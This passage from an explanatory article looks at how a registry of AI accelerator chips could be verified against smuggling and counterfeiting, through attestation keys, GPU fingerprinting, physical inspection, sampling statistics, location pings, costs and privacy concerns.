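Researchers disagree about how realistic this is. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe its connections is difficult and very likely to ruin the chip, and Nvidia's design does not try to defend against it. Tee and Happel, whose alternative to keys is described below, think someone with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might succeed. The research they cite shows extraction working only on chips other than Nvidia GPUs. A company hiding eight H100s would have little reason to try. A government hiding tens of thousands might, because it would have enough chips to ruin many while learning, though it would have to repeat the extraction for every chip whose entry it wanted to fill.

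A registry has some defense after someone steals a key. Nvidia runs a service that reports the current status of each device certificate, according to its *API Documentation*. Nvidia could revoke the stolen key's certificate so that the next check would fail, but only if it learned of the theft.

A holder can also relay the challenge to the real chip, as in the example of the empty case. Cutting the network connection, timing the reply, or tying the GPU to its machine helps against this. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* describes putting the GPU's signed report inside a second one signed by the server's main processor. A registry that recorded both identities would detect a GPU that began answering through a different server, but it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole server, because the two identities would still match.

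### Recognizing a chip by its flaws

Manufacturing makes every chip slightly different. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), Laor and colleagues told otherwise indistinguishable GPUs apart by these differences, using only a web page. They presented this as a privacy threat, because a website could use it to track a visitor. A registry could use the same differences to identify a chip without storing an identifier in it.

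Tee and Happel (2026) tested fingerprinting on Nvidia's H200 in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. Their program makes the chip's processing blocks race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. Tiny physical differences affect that order. The registry supplies a starting number, or seed, that determines which part of each block takes part and how long it waits. A new seed produces a new fingerprint, so a holder can't save one answer and reuse it.

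The researchers rented 24 H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and the other two as later checks, and matched each check to the most similar fingerprint on record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

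This result is promising, but the test was small. At the same 1.2 percent error rate, a registry that made 100,000 single-run checks would make about 1,200 mistakes. Every chip in the test was already on record, so the program only had to pick the right one out of 24. An inspector would also encounter unrecorded chips, and the program would still match each of them to the most similar chip on record. She would need a threshold for rejecting a match, and the test did not measure how well one would work.

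Tee and Happel say that researchers still need to test whether fingerprints survive aging, transport and temperature changes. They also acknowledge that the method fails if someone can simulate a chip quickly enough, or speed up the calculation to leave time for a longer journey. The second problem is serious when the fingerprint also has to establish location. Saving 1 percent of 2.9 seconds gives the holder 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through fiber to a chip 2,900 kilometers away and back. This problem does not arise when an inspector tests a disconnected server in person.

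Enrollment would take time too. Checking a chip every week for five years would require 260 unused seeds. At eight runs per seed, recording them would occupy the chip for about 100 minutes before sale. That seems acceptable for a product this expensive, but it can't be done for chips that have already left the factory.

### The checks side by side

The table assumes that the inspector chooses the part, brings her own software and cuts the network connection. "Attestation" includes comparison with the factory record. A fingerprint would in principle give the same results as attestation, if it proved reliable enough.

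| False part | Label | Heat sink off | Query | Benchmark | Laboratory | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty case with a copied sticker | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Dead GPU engraved as an H100 | Missed | Sometimes | No answer | No answer | Usually | No answer |
| Working A100 remarked as an H100 | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
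| The same A100, also cross-flashed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed on model name | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Different H100 on the registered board | Missed | Only by package code | Missed | Missed | Only by package code or signs of rework | Caught |
| H200 with a false brand label | Sometimes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H100 slowed and declared as an H20 | Missed | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Caught if it resets the speed | Caught |

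Only a physical examination can identify a dead GPU. The sensible rule is to treat a GPU that does not respond as having failed the check until the holder proves otherwise, for example by letting the inspector take it to a laboratory.

### How many parts to inspect

Nobody will inspect every accelerator, so a registry has to rely on samples. Let d be the share of entries that are false and s the probability that an inspection recognizes a false part. An inspection of one entry picked at random finds a false part with probability ds and finds nothing with probability 1 − ds. If the inspections are independent, the chance that n of them find at least one false part is

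1 − (1 − ds)ⁿ

For 95 percent confidence, (1 − ds)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which takes roughly 3/(ds) inspections when ds is small.

| Share of false entries (d) | Chance of recognizing a false part (s) | Inspections for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 | 59 |
| 5 percent | 0.5 | 119 |
| 5 percent | 0.1 | 598 |
| 1 percent | 1 | 299 |
| 1 percent | 0.5 | 598 |
| Any | 0 | No number is enough |

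The number of random inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the registry. Fifty-nine give about the same confidence of finding at least one false part among 10,000 entries as among a million, if 5 percent of the entries are false in both. Inspectors would probably find only a few of the false parts, but one confirmed fake gives investigators a reason to examine everything else its holder owns.

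Large frauds are easy to find with a check that works. If a company had replaced 74 of its 130 servers with dummies, an inspector who could recognize a dummy would have a better than 95 percent chance of finding one by opening four servers at random. The Super Micro audit covered 2,107 units. If all of them were dummies, as prosecutors' account suggests, opening one would have been enough. Counting labels on all 2,107 would not have exposed the fraud if the labels were good, because s is zero for a label check on a well-labeled dummy.

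The formula can also overstate the chance of detection, because inspections are often not independent. Suppose that half of all inspectors always recognize a certain dummy and the other half never do, so that s averages 0.5. If one inspector does all 119 inspections, the chance of finding a dummy is just under 50 percent instead of 95, because there is an even chance that this inspector can't recognize it. Rotating inspectors and using two different kinds of check both help.

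The choice of sites also matters. Inspecting 59 servers in an honest operator's data center reveals nothing about a dishonest operator's data center in another country. A random sample might require 59 separate trips, so a regulator will be tempted to inspect many chips at a few sites. That gives a good answer for those sites but a poor one for the registry as a whole.

False alarms limit how strict a check can be. If a test wrongly rejects 1 percent of genuine chips, it has about a 45 percent chance of rejecting at least one of 59 genuine chips. An inspector needs a second, more reliable test before she accuses anyone.

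### Rules for keeping the record

How well these checks work depends on what the registry recorded at the start. For the stronger ones, the manufacturer would have to record the public half of the device key, the package code, the number of working blocks and the serial number of the first board, in addition to the chip's serial number, holder and location. It could enroll fingerprints at the same time. An entry created later from the holder's own report gives an inspector much less to test, because a holder who has already substituted the chip would register the substitute.

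Alarms for duplicate keys cost very little to run. If a device responds with one key from Malaysia and, five minutes later, a device responds with the same key from an address in Europe, either someone has copied the key or one of the locations is false. The registry can also track which chips stay together. Semiconductor Engineering describes systems that repeatedly confirm which devices are nearby, so that moving one unnoticed would mean moving the whole group. This would show when a single GPU had left the group, but not where the group is.

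Once the registry has identified a chip due for destruction, it should have an inspector or trusted recycler watch the shredding, and close the entry only afterward. If the chip is already dead, the registry should keep the entry open and count the chip as missing until someone physically examines it. This would be tiresome for data centers with many chip failures, so a registry might let them store dead chips for examination in batches.

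Inspectors should also arrive with little warning. Rehman, who objected to the bill's "periodic" audits, points to nuclear inspections, where random or very short-notice visits are standard. In the Super Micro case, the group allegedly relabeled its dummies only the day before the officer's visit, so even a day's notice may be too much. If a surprise visit is impossible, the inspector can wait until she arrives to choose which boxes to open.

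### Cost, and the case for combining checks

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only location-checking system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET was less optimistic in 2026, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial." Neither assessment includes laboratory work or enrollment at the factory.

Human inspectors cost more. Avellar calls on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts this would fully close the bureau's resource gap. Private auditors accredited by BIS could share the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. It would have to prevent chip holders from choosing lenient auditors, like the "friendly" one in the Super Micro indictment.

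CSET's researchers tried to work out which method is most cost-effective, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "pings," the timed signals that Grunewald describes, met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

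CSET still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious pings, and each method covers a gap in the other. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts ping accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. Avellar adds that pings reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where the Super Micro dummies allegedly stood. Inspectors can open boxes in a warehouse, but they can't visit every warehouse each week.

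The simulation results also depend on how well smugglers can manipulate ping delays. IAPS describes how a holder could rent a private fiber line to shorten the delay or add waiting time to lengthen it. In one experiment it cites, attackers moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* replies that added delay tends to produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. A registry makes spoofing harder because the holder has to make the chip appear near its recorded address, not just outside China, though this would still be easy for a chip in Shenzhen registered in Hong Kong.

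### Feasibility and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster also said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

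Nvidia's later announcement, on November 30, is better evidence than a remembered conversation. Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence, which customers can use for BIS audits, already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, so it is hard to argue that such checks are infeasible on recent chips. That figure doesn't show whether the checks would withstand a determined smuggler, since the customers using the tool so far may have had no reason to cheat. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and did not list the models it covers.

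IAPS distinguishes opponents by their resources and by how much they fear being caught. An American technology company has little to gain from cheating, so even a weak check will probably deter it. A front company will spend money on deception but wants to stay hidden, so random inspections and alerts about duplicates are useful against it. A hostile government may not care if anyone notices, so IAPS expects imperfect checks mainly to raise its costs and catch occasional mistakes.

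Privacy objections concern who would see the data. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that foreign customers will lose trust in chips that report on them. A critic in Tech Policy Press thinks the bill could do more harm than good. Attestation itself can reveal roughly where a customer's machines are, because Nvidia's remote attestation service collects IP addresses, according to the privacy notice in the company's *NRAS Introduction*.

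Supporters answer that the government would see very little. The Center for AI Safety says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a government backdoor, because checking a chip's location doesn't involve decrypting anything. A signed challenge also identifies the GPU without revealing what its owner is computing.

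That reply is convincing for location checks that companies run themselves, but less so for the central registry that the March text would let Commerce keep. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want such a list. Keeping device keys, addresses and owners' names in separate databases would reduce the damage from a leak, and an inspector checking one building needs only that building's entries.
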